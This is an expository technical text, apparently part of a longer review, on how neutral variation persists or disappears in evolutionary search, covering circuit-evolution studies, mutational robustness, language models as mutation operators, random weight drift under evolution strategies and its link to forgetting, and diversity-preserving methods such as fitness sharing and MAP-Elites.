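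Collins (2006), in *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, argued that Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) was significantly worse at finding solutions than their frequency would warrant. Collins attributed this to bias in how CGP samples circuits, which arises because its encoding makes room for neutral changes. One plausible mechanism is that inactive nodes leave few active gates, and a circuit needs at least 11 two-input gates to read all 12 inputs. In the 2005 version of the paper, a simple random sampler without inactive material did considerably better than CGP on the same problem.

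This criticism is convincing for parity, where there are no gradual improvements for neutral walks to reach. Neutral walks could still be useful on problems with several partial improvements separated by plateaus, like the three-line maze program. The criticism also shows that a success rate means little without a comparison to random sampling.

Atkinson and colleagues instead added neutral mutations by design. Their method evolves circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and after each generation it rewrites the surviving circuit with a law of logic that preserves its output for every input. De Morgan's law, for example, turns "not (a and b)" into "(not a) or (not b)". The two forms behave identically, but a single mutation can turn them into different circuits. If a mutation connects the OR gate in the second form directly to *a*, the result is "a or (not b)". The first form can reach that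 function in one mutation only if the circuit already contains a spare gate that computes "not a".

They tested several sets of rules on 12 circuit problems, running each combination 100 times with 100 gates per circuit and the (1+4) rule. Every run found a perfect circuit, so they compared the median number of evaluations needed. The table shows four of the problems. The comparator is a circuit with four inputs and 18 outputs.

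| Circuit | No added rules | De Morgan and double negation | Identity laws | Copying and merging gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit adder | 162,003 | 49,200 | 73,275 | 103,393 |
| 3-bit adder | 742,948 | 186,647 | 279,140 | 592,815 |
| 3-bit multiplier | 1,326,880 | 678,403 | 591,748 | 975,558 |
| Comparator | 408,448 | 453,730 | 298,758 | 576,263 |

The identity laws replace a signal with an equivalent such as "a and a" or "not not a". For every problem, at least one set of rules gave a significant improvement, and combining De Morgan's laws with the identity laws reduced the number of evaluations for the 3-bit adder to 162,568. The comparator was the main exception, since only the identity laws helped. Copying and merging made it significantly slower, and De Morgan's laws with double negation made no significant difference.

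The added rules also made circuits larger. On the 3-bit adder, an average of about 97 of the 100 gates were active with De Morgan and double negation, compared with 51 without added rules. To test whether size alone explained the gain, Atkinson and colleagues repeated some runs with 50 and 150 gates. On both adders, the De Morgan set did about as well with 50 gates as with 100, and worse with 150, which is the opposite of what should happen if larger circuits were simply better. This also counts against Miller and Smith's view that more inactive material helps, since the search improved as inactive material became scarcer. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that inactive material may matter only when a search has no other source of neutral changes.

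The unmodified search already accepted equal-scoring children, so these experiments tested whether adding carefully chosen neutral moves helps, not whether neutral walks help at all. The rewriting also takes computing time, which Atkinson and colleagues did not measure. The choice of gates mattered too. With NAND and NOR gates in place of NOT, and no added rules, the search needed 309,570 evaluations for the 3-bit adder and 147,343 for the comparator. The combined rules needed fewer evaluations for the adder but 399,140 for the comparator.

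Galván considers it ill-posed to ask whether neutrality helps or hinders search in general, because the answer depends on the class of problem, the encoding and the mutation operators. He attributes the lack of consensus to inconsistent definitions of neutrality, the many ways to add it, and studies that measure only final performance. Complex test problems add to the difficulty because they mix several effects. The comparator and parity results support his view. Galván also points to a more modest benefit for compute-intensive searches over neural networks. If a mutation changes only inactive genes, the search can reuse the old score instead of training and testing the network again.

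Circuits are unusually safe from hidden traits because their tests cover every possible input. Two perfect circuits must therefore behave identically, though two imperfect circuits with the same number of errors can make different errors. In the maze tests, by contrast, a neutral walk between two agents with perfect scores may pass from trait A to trait B without anyone noticing.

### Why neutral walks favour robust variants

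Neutral variants have equal scores, but their mutated offspring may not. For example, most mutations may be harmless in one variant but cause a crash in another. The first variant has more mutational robustness, meaning its behaviour is less sensitive to mutation. Over several generations, it tends to leave more surviving descendants than the second, despite having the same score.

van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out the consequences for a large population. They assume that variants on a neutral network score equally and that mutants off the network score much worse and leave few descendants. Each variant's share of the population then depends on how many mutants arrive from its neighbours. If P(s) is the share of variant s, the shares settle where

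λ P(s) = sum of P(t) over all equal-scoring neighbours t of s

The same number λ applies to every variant. It is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. It also equals the average neutral degree in the population.

The three maze programs that score 1 are a simple example, assuming line 3 never works. The middle program has two equal-scoring neighbours and the others have one each. Solving the equation gives λ = √2 (about 1.41), with 41% of the population at the middle program and 29% at each of the others. A single lineage that tries one random mutation at a time, and rejects it if the score falls, spends a third of its time at each program, so its average neutral degree is 1.33, compared with 1.41 for the population.

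van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, in which the score depends only on the shape the molecule folds into. For one shape they listed a complete neutral network of 51,028 sequences. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutants, and on average 12.0 of them kept the shape, with a range from 1 to 24. The theory predicted that large populations would move to sequences where the average was 15.7. The simulated populations reached this figure whether they started from sensitive or robust sequences. They therefore tolerated 29% of mutations instead of 22%, without any reward for doing so.

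A population's tendency to accumulate robust variants depends on its size multiplied by the mutation rate per copy. When this product is far below 1, the whole population usually consists of a single variant and moves over the network like one lineage, with no tendency toward robust variants. In the RNA simulations, the effect grew with the product and levelled off at about 500. A genetic algorithm with 20 agents and one mutation per offspring has a product of 20, so it would probably show only part of the effect. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applied the theory to proteins and estimated that large populations would settle where about 51% of single-letter changes to the gene are tolerable, which is higher than the average over the network.

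A CGP search has only one parent, but producing four children per generation gives it a similar, weaker preference for variants with many equal-scoring neighbours. The search moves whenever at least one child scores the same as the parent, and it arrives more often at variants with many such neighbours. If no better variant is within reach, a (1+4) search on the RNA network would spend about 1.4 times as long at a sequence with 24 equal-scoring neighbours as at one with 12. With one child per generation, it would spend the same time at both.

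Robustness to mutation can outweigh a better score. Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001) studied self-copying computer programs in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. From each of 40 ancestors, they evolved one population at a low mutation rate and another at four times that rate. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the faster one always lost once the rate was high enough.

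Suppose one program copies itself 1.5 times as fast as another but tolerates only 10% of mutations, while the slower one tolerates 60%, and all other mutations are fatal. If a fraction μ of copies mutate, the fast program's rate of intact copying is 1.5 × (1 − 0.9μ) and the slow program's is 1 − 0.4μ. The slow program makes intact copies faster when more than about 53% of copies carry a mutation. This effect is called "survival of the flattest" because the fast program sits on a high but narrow fitness peak, where most mutations are fatal, and the slow one sits on a lower but flatter area.

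A hidden trait can spread if it makes mutation less likely to ruin an agent's offspring. Suppose that a genetic algorithm replaces all 20 agents each generation, and that agents with trait A score the same as agents with trait B, but mutation ruins 20% of A's offspring and 30% of B's. The expected ratio of As to Bs then grows by a factor of 8/7, or about 14%, per generation. This advantage is well above the nearly neutral threshold for 20 agents, and without drift, A would go from half the population to 90% in about 16 generations. In the terms of the Price equation, A covaries positively with the number of descendants over two generations, but comparing the scores of unmutated As and Bs would not reveal this advantage.

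Something similar may happen in PBT when it changes the hyperparameters of new copies. Agents that can still learn well when their hyperparameters change would then leave more descendants, which would inherit their hidden traits. The effect on any particular trait would depend on whether it correlates with this tolerance.

Which variants are robust depends on how the search mutates them. In Toussaint's *Self-adaptive exploration in evolutionary search*, genomes with the same outward result could have very different offspring, and lineages moved towards shorter genomes whose mutations matched the structure of the problem. By contrast, Atkinson and colleagues' rewriting rules pushed circuits towards more active gates. A search that favours short programs may lose a rule for locked doors because a mutation could break any unused line, while a search that fills its programs with redundant logic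 may keep the rule.

Robustness to mutation is also different from robustness to new situations. An agent that can still solve mazes after random changes to its weights may get stuck at a locked door. More robustness does not always make further progress easier, either. Atkinson and colleagues cite work by Hu and Banzhaf on small programs in which the relationship was complex, and the capacity to evolve did not simply rise or fall with robustness. The weights of a large network can also move at random without changing its score. This happens in evolution strategies, although the search there keeps no population of variants.

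### Language models as mutation operators

Classical mutation picks changes at random, whereas a language model's changes depend on the code it learned from. The model may therefore produce some forms of program more often than others, regardless of score. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this bias by removing selection. They asked a model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid program without running or scoring it.

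The programs control an agent in a gridworld, a simple environment of square cells. The agent can move forward, turn or do nothing, and it can check whether the cell in front or to either side is empty or contains a wall, a hazard or a resource. The language is small, with conditions, loops, sequences and the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons in each chain. A skeleton keeps a program's control structure but replaces details such as "turn left" or "wall ahead" with general labels, so two programs that differ only in which way they turn have the same skeleton.

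The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. In 71% of chains the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs, and in 87% it produced fewer than 20 skeletons. The median chain had about ten skeletons. Another 150 chains, run for comparison, used a classical operator that replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with random code. Those chains averaged about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons.

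Most chains of rewrites produced new forms for the first 50 to 100 steps and then mainly returned to earlier ones. Short cycles were common, and in one chain the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

Wording made a large difference, as shown by 30 repeated chains for each of four prompts:

| Instruction to the model | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
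| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first prompt nearly matched the classical operator. Repeated runs of the same prompt gave similar results. However, Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict a prompt's performance from its wording, and prompts with similar meanings could give very different results.

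The last row may reflect the request for a small change, which should keep the skeleton, whereas the classical operator often makes larger changes. But small changes alone would not produce so few distinct programs. The short example program that Gurkan and colleagues print has two sensor checks, with 12 possibilities each, and three actions, with four possibilities each, so its skeleton fits 12² × 4³ = 9,216 programs. A random walk that changed one detail at a time would visit more than 250 of them in 300 steps. The model produced only 52 distinct programs, which shows that it favors some over others.

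The variety of programs also depended on the model. Across seven model configurations with the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. Each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, so the ranking of models is less certain than the effect of the prompts.

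The experiment has two larger limits. It used one small, specialised language, and models may behave differently in a language like Python, which they have seen far more often. It also compared only the programs' text. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" keeps the skeleton but can change the agent's route completely, while two programs with different skeletons can behave identically. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many hidden traits the chains lost. Measuring that would require testing the programs' behaviour, including in situations that an ordinary evaluation leaves out.

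Still, it shows that a biased mutation operator can reduce variety without selection. This change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, like a bias in training. Suppose every program gets the same score, and a language model's rewrites turn trait B into trait A 10% of the time and A into B 1% of the time. The expected share of Bs then falls from 50% to 13% after 20 rewrites and settles at about 9%.

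An engineer could distinguish this loss from drift by changing the population size or by comparing separate groups. A larger population slows drift but doesn't change a bias in mutation. If ten separate groups each start half A and half B, drift should leave about five with each trait, whereas the biased rewrites described above would make A predominate in almost all ten. Gurkan and colleagues cite an analysis of LLaMEA, a system in which language models design optimisation algorithms. The analysis found that independent runs clustered around structurally similar programs, but selection also acted in those runs, so the clustering could have more than one cause.

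Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection might instead push a model away from the forms it produces most often. They recommend running mutation chains without selection before a search, to find prompts that keep producing new forms. The same chains could be used to test hidden traits by putting each program in front of a locked door and counting how often a rewrite turned A into B and how often it turned B into A. An archive can preserve only variants that the search has already found, so it won't contain any programs with trait B if the model never writes one.

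## Random weight movement in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) carry only one set of weights from step to step, so neutral variation persists as changes to those weights rather than as differences among agents. By the end of a run, the weights differ from their starting values, often in ways that don't affect the score.

### The update rule

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to train all the weights of language models with billions of them. Let θ be the parent's list of d weights. At each step, the method draws N lists of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N, each made of d independent standard normal numbers. Offspring i has the weights θ + σεᵢ and receives a score Rᵢ. The method then converts the scores into z-scores, Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/standard deviation, and moves the parent:

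θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

The noise scale σ sets how far the offspring are from the parent, and α is the step size. Offspring that score below average have negative z-scores, so the parent moves away from their noise. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 offspring per step, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks used 10,000 or more.

Suppose some of a maze agent's weights matter only at locked doors. If an offspring turns corners unusually well, the update adds a share of all its noise to the parent, including the noise in the locked-door weights. Those changes hitchhike on the better cornering, much as trait B did when PBT copied an entire winner. The next step adds another random change to the same weights.

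### Why neutral directions perform a random walk

If a weight has no effect on the score, its noise in offspring i, eᵢ, is independent of that offspring's z-score, Zᵢ. For any given set of z-scores, the weight's change is (α/N) × ΣZᵢeᵢ, which has a mean of zero and a variance of (α²/N²) × ΣZᵢ². The squares of N z-scores add up to N, so the variance is α²/N.

Each step uses fresh noise, so the variances add up to α²T/N after T steps. Adding them over d neutral weights gives the expected squared length of the displacement:

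E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²dT/N

The same holds for any neutral direction, meaning any fixed combination of changes to several weights that leaves the score alone.

Converting the scores to z-scores keeps the steps of this walk from shrinking as the offspring's scores become more alike. Even tiny differences due to luck count as much as large ones, so the weights keep moving after learning has stopped. The exception is a step in which all offspring score exactly the same, because there are no differences to scale.

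Learning is still possible because movement in a useful direction accumulates faster than random movement. If the score rises steadily in one direction and nothing else affects it, the parent moves an average of α per step in that direction, or 100α in 100 steps. Over the same 100 steps, the random movement in any single direction is typically α√(100/30), or about 1.8α.

The score can also hold a weight in place, if moving the weight in either direction lowers the score. Suppose each step undoes an average of 1% of such a weight's displacement. Its variance then levels off at the value a free random walk reaches in about 50 steps. The weight is effectively neutral in a run of ten steps, but clearly not in a run of 500. Run length matters here much as population size does for nearly neutral traits in PBT.

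### Checking the law on a language model

Hoy, Wang and Pan, in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, derived this law and tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4,022,468,096 weights. They used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 and trained the model on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each. After the first task, the predicted length is

√(0.00075² × 4,022,468,096 × 100/30) ≈ 86.8

The measured length was 87.28. The other three measurements also fit. The last column is for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

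| ES steps | Predicted length | Measured length | Length under GRPO after the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

In separate 500-step runs on a single task, the squared length of the weight displacement grew almost perfectly linearly. The slope was 3.6% below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for Llama-3.2-3B. Under GRPO, the displacement levelled off within about 50 steps.

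Hoy and colleagues conclude that nearly all directions behave as flat. The total length is weak evidence for this, because a model in which every weight mattered a little would follow the law almost as closely. The random part of each step has a length of about 8.7, while the part guided by the score averages at most α, or 0.00075, however strongly the weights affect the score. Even if all the guidance pointed back to the starting weights, it would slow the growth in squared length by only about 0.2% at a distance of 87.

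Small groups of weights provide a better test, because guidance can make up a larger part of their movement. The normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, have at most a few thousand weights each. In Llama, the squared displacement of most of these layers rose quickly and then levelled off, reaching 90% of its final value by about step 130 instead of step 450. We would expect this if the score held the weights in place.

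An individual weight typically moves only α√(100/30), or 0.0014, in 100 steps and 0.0027 in 400. Suppose an agent switches from trait A to trait B once its weights have moved 0.003 in one particular neutral direction. The chance that it has trait B is 1.4% after 100 steps and 14% after 400. Two runs from the same starting agent could therefore end with different traits, although neither run's population ever contained both.

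### Four tasks with ES and GRPO

Hoy and colleagues used 200 training examples for each task. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number from given numbers, Math and Chemistry consist of problems in those subjects, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on each task, ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
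|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Math | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

By their estimate, ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO at 100 steps and 11 times as much at 300, so the table does not compare efficiency.

When they trained one model on all four tasks in turn, 300 steps per task clearly damaged performance on earlier tasks, so they used 100. Some loss remained. Over three runs, average Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 75.4% after the second task to 64.9% after the fourth, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points between runs. Under GRPO it stayed at about 70%. In a single run with Llama, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. ES preserved Qwen's Chemistry performance better, ending at 73.8%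 against 66.1% for GRPO, though GRPO's Chemistry results varied a lot between runs.

ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, and it changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left about 88% practically unchanged. The two displacements were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.0001 after training on Countdown. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.000016, so the methods shared a little more movement than chance would produce.

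Hoy and colleagues also looked for a loss barrier, a region of poor performance between the two solutions. They averaged the ES and GRPO weights in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, and found no sharp drop in accuracy on the four tasks. This fits the idea that most of the difference between the solutions is neutral for those tasks, though it may not be neutral for others.

### Output changes on other tasks

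Hoy and colleagues used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much training changed the model's answers. It is zero when the probabilities of all outputs stay the same and rises as they change. After each stage, they measured it on all four tasks and divided the average for the three tasks not being trained by the value for the task being trained. This ratio averaged 0.53 under ES and 0.23 under GRPO.

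The standard deviations between runs were 0.41 and 0.11. With only three runs per method, a gap this size in the averages could easily be due to chance. The medians are more consistent, with a larger change under ES in all 12 comparisons (three untrained tasks at each of four stages). For example, training on Math changed Chemistry outputs by a median of 0.313 under ES and 0.010 under GRPO. The three ES values ranged from 0.272 to 1.276.

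These results help explain a seemingly opposite finding by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to give concise answers and found a much lower KL divergence under ES than under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found the same on Countdown, the trained task in their first stage, where the median KL divergence was 0.200 under ES and 0.381 under GRPO. But ES had already changed the outputs more than GRPO on the three tasks the model had not yet trained on. A low KL divergence on the training task therefore does not mean that a model has stayed the same on other tasks.

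Results on two general tests were mixed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 3.7 points over the four stages of ES, from 77.5% to 73.8%, and rose by 0.8 points under GRPO. The loss under ES is much larger than the test's sampling error of about 0.4 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, accuracy rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. These changes may be mostly noise, because IFEval has only 541 prompts and a sampling error of about 1.7 points.

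Random movement can harm an untrained ability even if it has no preferred direction. Suppose that the loss on some other ability rises by ½qδ² when the model moves a distance δ in a given direction, where q is the curvature. If the training score is flat in all these directions, the average of δ² in each is α²T/N. The expected harm is then

½ × (α²T/N) × (sum of the curvatures)

Harm should therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps. The MMLU score had fallen by 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, which is roughly linear. The training task also changed at each stage, so the steady decline may have other causes.

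The directions that matter in this formula are neutral for the training task but curved for some other task. They could include weights used to recall facts that Countdown never requires, or weights that a maze agent uses only at locked doors. A direction can also be neutral over a short distance and harmful further out. Hoy and colleagues moved the original model by increasing distances in random directions and in the direction ES had taken, and performance on the general tests declined similarly in both cases. GRPO's direction did more damage over the same distance, but GRPO moved the model only about a hundredth as far as ES did.

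### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, blame forgetting on these large, widespread changes. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Under ES, Countdown accuracy neared its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling until training stopped at step 500, ending about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

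They found that displacement was associated with forgetting in one model, with one training task and one test of earlier abilities. Their GRPO runs included a small penalty on KL divergence, which could have protected HellaSwag performance. Hoy and colleagues switched that penalty off and GRPO still moved the weights very little, so the penalty is not needed to explain the difference in displacement.

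In August 2026, Ba, Zheng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that a large displacement need not cause forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on DeepScaleR, a harder set. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but average accuracy on other tasks changed little. Ba and colleagues suggest that the model in the earlier study had overfitted its small training set.

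The experiments also differed in how far they moved the weights. The second-to-last column of this table gives the typical random movement of one weight, α√(T/N), calculated from each study's settings.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Movement per weight | Other abilities after ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 200 for each of four tasks | 0.0014 to 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points, IFEval up 2.2 |
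| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | Three models, 1.5B to 7B | About 7,500 | 0.0007 | Average of five tests: down 0.5 to up 1.4 points |
| Ba and colleagues, DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 40,000 | 0.0011 | Average of four tests: up 1.1 points |

Abdi and colleagues and Ba and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so their displacements are directly comparable. The first run moved the model about three times as far as the GSM8K run. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the first run should have done about nine times as much harm, so a 10% loss there would correspond to a loss of about 1% in the GSM8K run. A loss that small would be hard to notice in an average over five tests, none of which was HellaSwag. The two results are therefore compatible, and the August experiments do not show that the longer displacement would have been harmless.

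Overfitting remains a possible cause of the forgetting, but Ba and colleagues did not test this by repeating their training on a small set. Overfitting also can't explain why moving the weights in random directions damaged the model in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, since those moves involved no training data. Training on 200 and on 7,500 examples, with the same step size, population size and number of steps, could separate the effects of overfitting and random movement. Another control would shuffle the scores among the offspring at every step. The weights would then move about as far, but the model would learn nothing, so any forgetting would come from random movement alone.

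For their second argument, Ba and colleagues took every weight that had changed by 0.001 or less during training and returned it to its original value. This reset 62% to 79% of the changed weights, yet accuracy on the trained task stayed within half a point. They infer that a small subset of larger changes produces the gains.

Purely random movement would also leave most changes small. For the GSM8K runs, a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.0007 would put about 86% of changes below 0.001, and the measured shares were 78% to 79%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the test can't show which changes produced a gain, because accuracy was slightly lower after ES than before training (91.0% against 91.8%). The researchers checked the reset models only on the trained task, so the small changes could still affect other abilities even if they are neutral on that task.

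The results on other tasks also depend on the measure. For models trained on GSM8K, ES raised the average share of problems from other tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 0.1 to 1.6 points. GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more than ES did for all three models. An average can also hide a loss on one task. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, fell from 27.6% to 24.9% under ES and to 25.0% under GRPO.

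Researchers at Cognizant, where Qiu and several co-authors work, take a third position. *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies* reports that performance on earlier tasks often recovers during ES training, and that similar losses can occur with reinforcement learning. Recovery would make sense if an ability depended on only a few of the directions in which the weights randomly move, because a random walk in a few directions often returns near its starting point. If the harm were spread over millions of directions, the ups and downs would mostly cancel and performance would decline steadily. Cognizant says in a post about the work, *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), that ES can keep learning new tasks while preserving existing abilities.

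### Limiting the movement

The length of the random walk is proportional to the step size and to the square root of the number of steps, and inversely proportional to the square root of the population size. Stopping early is the simplest way to limit it. In the run by Abdi and colleagues, 60% of the expected squared displacement came after step 200, when Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving. But stopping early can lower accuracy. In the single-task runs by Hoy and colleagues, accuracy on Chemistry rose from 68.1% after 100 steps to 76.5% after 300.

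A larger population reduces random movement without reducing the average guided movement. Doubling N from 30 to 60 would cut the length after 100 steps from 87 to 61. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would have the same effect, and would make the same progress on a steady slope. Either change doubles the number of offspring tested. For a fixed amount of progress, the squared length is inversely proportional to the total number of offspring tested, so reducing ES's displacement to GRPO's 1.00 would take about 7,500 times as many offspring.

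The training score is a poor guide to whether a population is large enough to limit random weight movement. Ba and colleagues found that with a 3-billion-weight model, 16 offspring per step did almost as well as 64, scoring 0.900 after 300 training steps compared with 0.903. They conclude that larger models need smaller populations. But with the same step size, 16 offspring produce twice the random displacement of 64.

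A penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values could also limit the random walk. If each step removed 1% of the displacement, the random part would level off at a length of about 62 under the settings of Hoy and colleagues, instead of reaching 174 after 400 steps. The penalty would also hold back learning. On a steady slope, it would reduce the guided movement after 400 steps to about a quarter of its size without the penalty, and the random movement to about a third. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero instead of their starting values. Qiu and colleagues used neither this penalty nor weight decay.

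Another option is to subtract a penalty from an offspring's score when its outputs on a set of reference prompts differ from the original model's. Some previously neutral directions would then affect the score. But the guided part of each step would still average no more than α, so the penalty would barely reduce the total displacement. It could only limit movement along directions that strongly affect the reference outputs. For a maze agent, the reference set would have to include a locked door, or the weights that determine what the agent does there would continue to move at random.

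## Methods that keep different variants in the population

Researchers have developed many methods to keep a population from becoming uniform, mostly so that a search doesn't settle too early on a mediocre solution. Whether a method would keep both trait A and trait B depends on what it uses to measure the difference between two agents.

### Fitness sharing and crowding

Fitness sharing divides each agent's score by the number of agents similar to it, counting itself. Suppose a population has 15 agents of type A and five of type B, all scoring 60, and agents count as similar if they do the same thing at a locked door. Each A gets a shared score of 4 and each B gets 12. The two groups have equal totals, so a genetic algorithm that copies agents in proportion to their shared scores draws half of the next generation from each group on average. The same is true for any starting mix that includes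 both types. A trait disappears only if all 20 draws come from the other group, and the chance of losing either trait is about one in 524,000 per generation. Without sharing, a population of 20 split evenly between the two traits loses one of them after about 28 generations on average.

Sharing also preserves traits that lower the score. If B lowered an agent's score by 10%, Bs would still make up about 47% of the population.

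In crowding, a new agent replaces the existing agent it most resembles. If resemblance depends on behaviour at locked doors, a new A replaces an old A, and the numbers of As and Bs change only when mutation or training turns one into the other.

Both methods need a measure of similarity, and comparing weights or program text is a poor one. Legg and Hutter (2005) point out in *Fitness Uniform Deletion* that two neural networks can look totally different and behave identically, and that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. The opposite error, treating different variants as similar, is just as damaging for a hidden trait. If an A and a B differ in only a few weights, sharing treats them as near-duplicates and drift continues as before.

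### Protecting a spread of scores

Legg and Hutter's method compares individuals only by their scores. It divides the range of possible scores into levels and, when the population is full, deletes a random individual from the level with the most members. This prevents any level from taking over the population and protects individuals with unusual scores from deletion.

On a travelling salesman problem with 20 cities and a set covering problem, this worked better than random deletion at every population size and selection strength they tried. On a logic problem with 150 variables it did not help, and with weak selection it did slightly worse. They could measure diversity directly on the logic problem, by counting the variables on which two candidates differed. Diversity rose considerably in the whole population but hardly changed among the best candidates.

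This rule does not directly protect equal-scoring variants. A and B always belong to the same level, and deletion within a level is random, so drift continues there, as it does under Hutter and Legg's related selection rule. If B lowered the score enough to put its carriers in a less crowded level, the rule would protect them, so it can preserve a harmful version of B while losing a harmless one.

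### Islands and sub-populations

Separate groups can keep different traits even if similarity is never measured, but only while copying between groups is rare. The effect of this copying also depends on what is copied.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) splits 32 PBT agents into four groups of eight. The fastest group copies every million training steps and the slowest every 50 million. Each time a group copies, its two worst agents copy from its two best. The next two worst copy from other groups if those groups have better agents. When an agent in a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes the weights but gets its hyperparameters from its own group's best agent. This protects the slower groups from hyperparameters that help only in the short run.

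Hidden traits in the weights can move between groups in both directions. Suppose a lineage outranks all others and already fills the three faster groups. It would take two of the eight places in the slowest group after one copying step, six after two, and all eight after three. Separating the groups gives other lineages more time to improve, but it does not specifically preserve B.

Doulazmi and colleagues report that the method achieved higher long-term rewards than ordinary PBT on simulated control tasks. It also helped when they did not tune hyperparameters, a setting where repeated copying could still make ordinary PBT fail. This is good evidence that lost diversity can harm performance, though it doesn't show which differences between the agents mattered.

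Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT also uses groups, but it scores one group's members on current performance and the other groups' members on how fast their networks improve under the next group's hyperparameters. Neither score depends on how a policy behaves at locked doors. The groups had eight members for image classification and 18 for reinforcement learning, where training is noisier.

Restarts are another way to break up a uniform population, and *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) adds them to PBT. Both versions of a hidden trait can survive a restart if each agent keeps its own weights, but only the best agent's version remains if every agent restarts from that agent's weights.

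### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search selects agents that behave differently from those seen before, whatever their scores. It compares agents by a behaviour descriptor, a chosen numerical summary of what a policy does. *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies* (Derek and Isola, 2021) gives the example of an agent's final position in a maze. By this descriptor, two agents that reach the same exit are identical, even if one went left round an obstacle and the other went right.

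MAP-Elites sorts agents by a descriptor into a grid like OpenEvolve's and keeps the best-scoring agent found so far in each cell. It creates new candidates by mutating copies of the agents in the grid.

Suppose an engineer adds a probe maze with a locked door. An agent's result in this maze does not count towards its score, but the descriptor records how long the agent touches the door. One cell is for agents that touch it for less than five seconds, and the other is for the rest. Four candidates arrive in turn, and the occupant of a cell wins any tie. The last column shows what happens if the descriptor records average speed instead, which puts all four candidates in the same cell.

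| Candidate | Score | Brief-contact cell | Long-contact cell | Single cell for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 70 | A1 | Empty | A1 |
| B1 | 70 | A1 | B1 | A1 |
| B2 | 71 | A1 | B2 | B2 |
| A2 | 72 | A2 | B2 | A2 |

The same agents with the same scores produce different archives depending on the descriptor. When the descriptor is door contact, the archive ends with the best A and the best B, and neither can ever remove the other. When it is speed, B1 loses to A1 only because B1 arrived later, and no B is left after A2 arrives.

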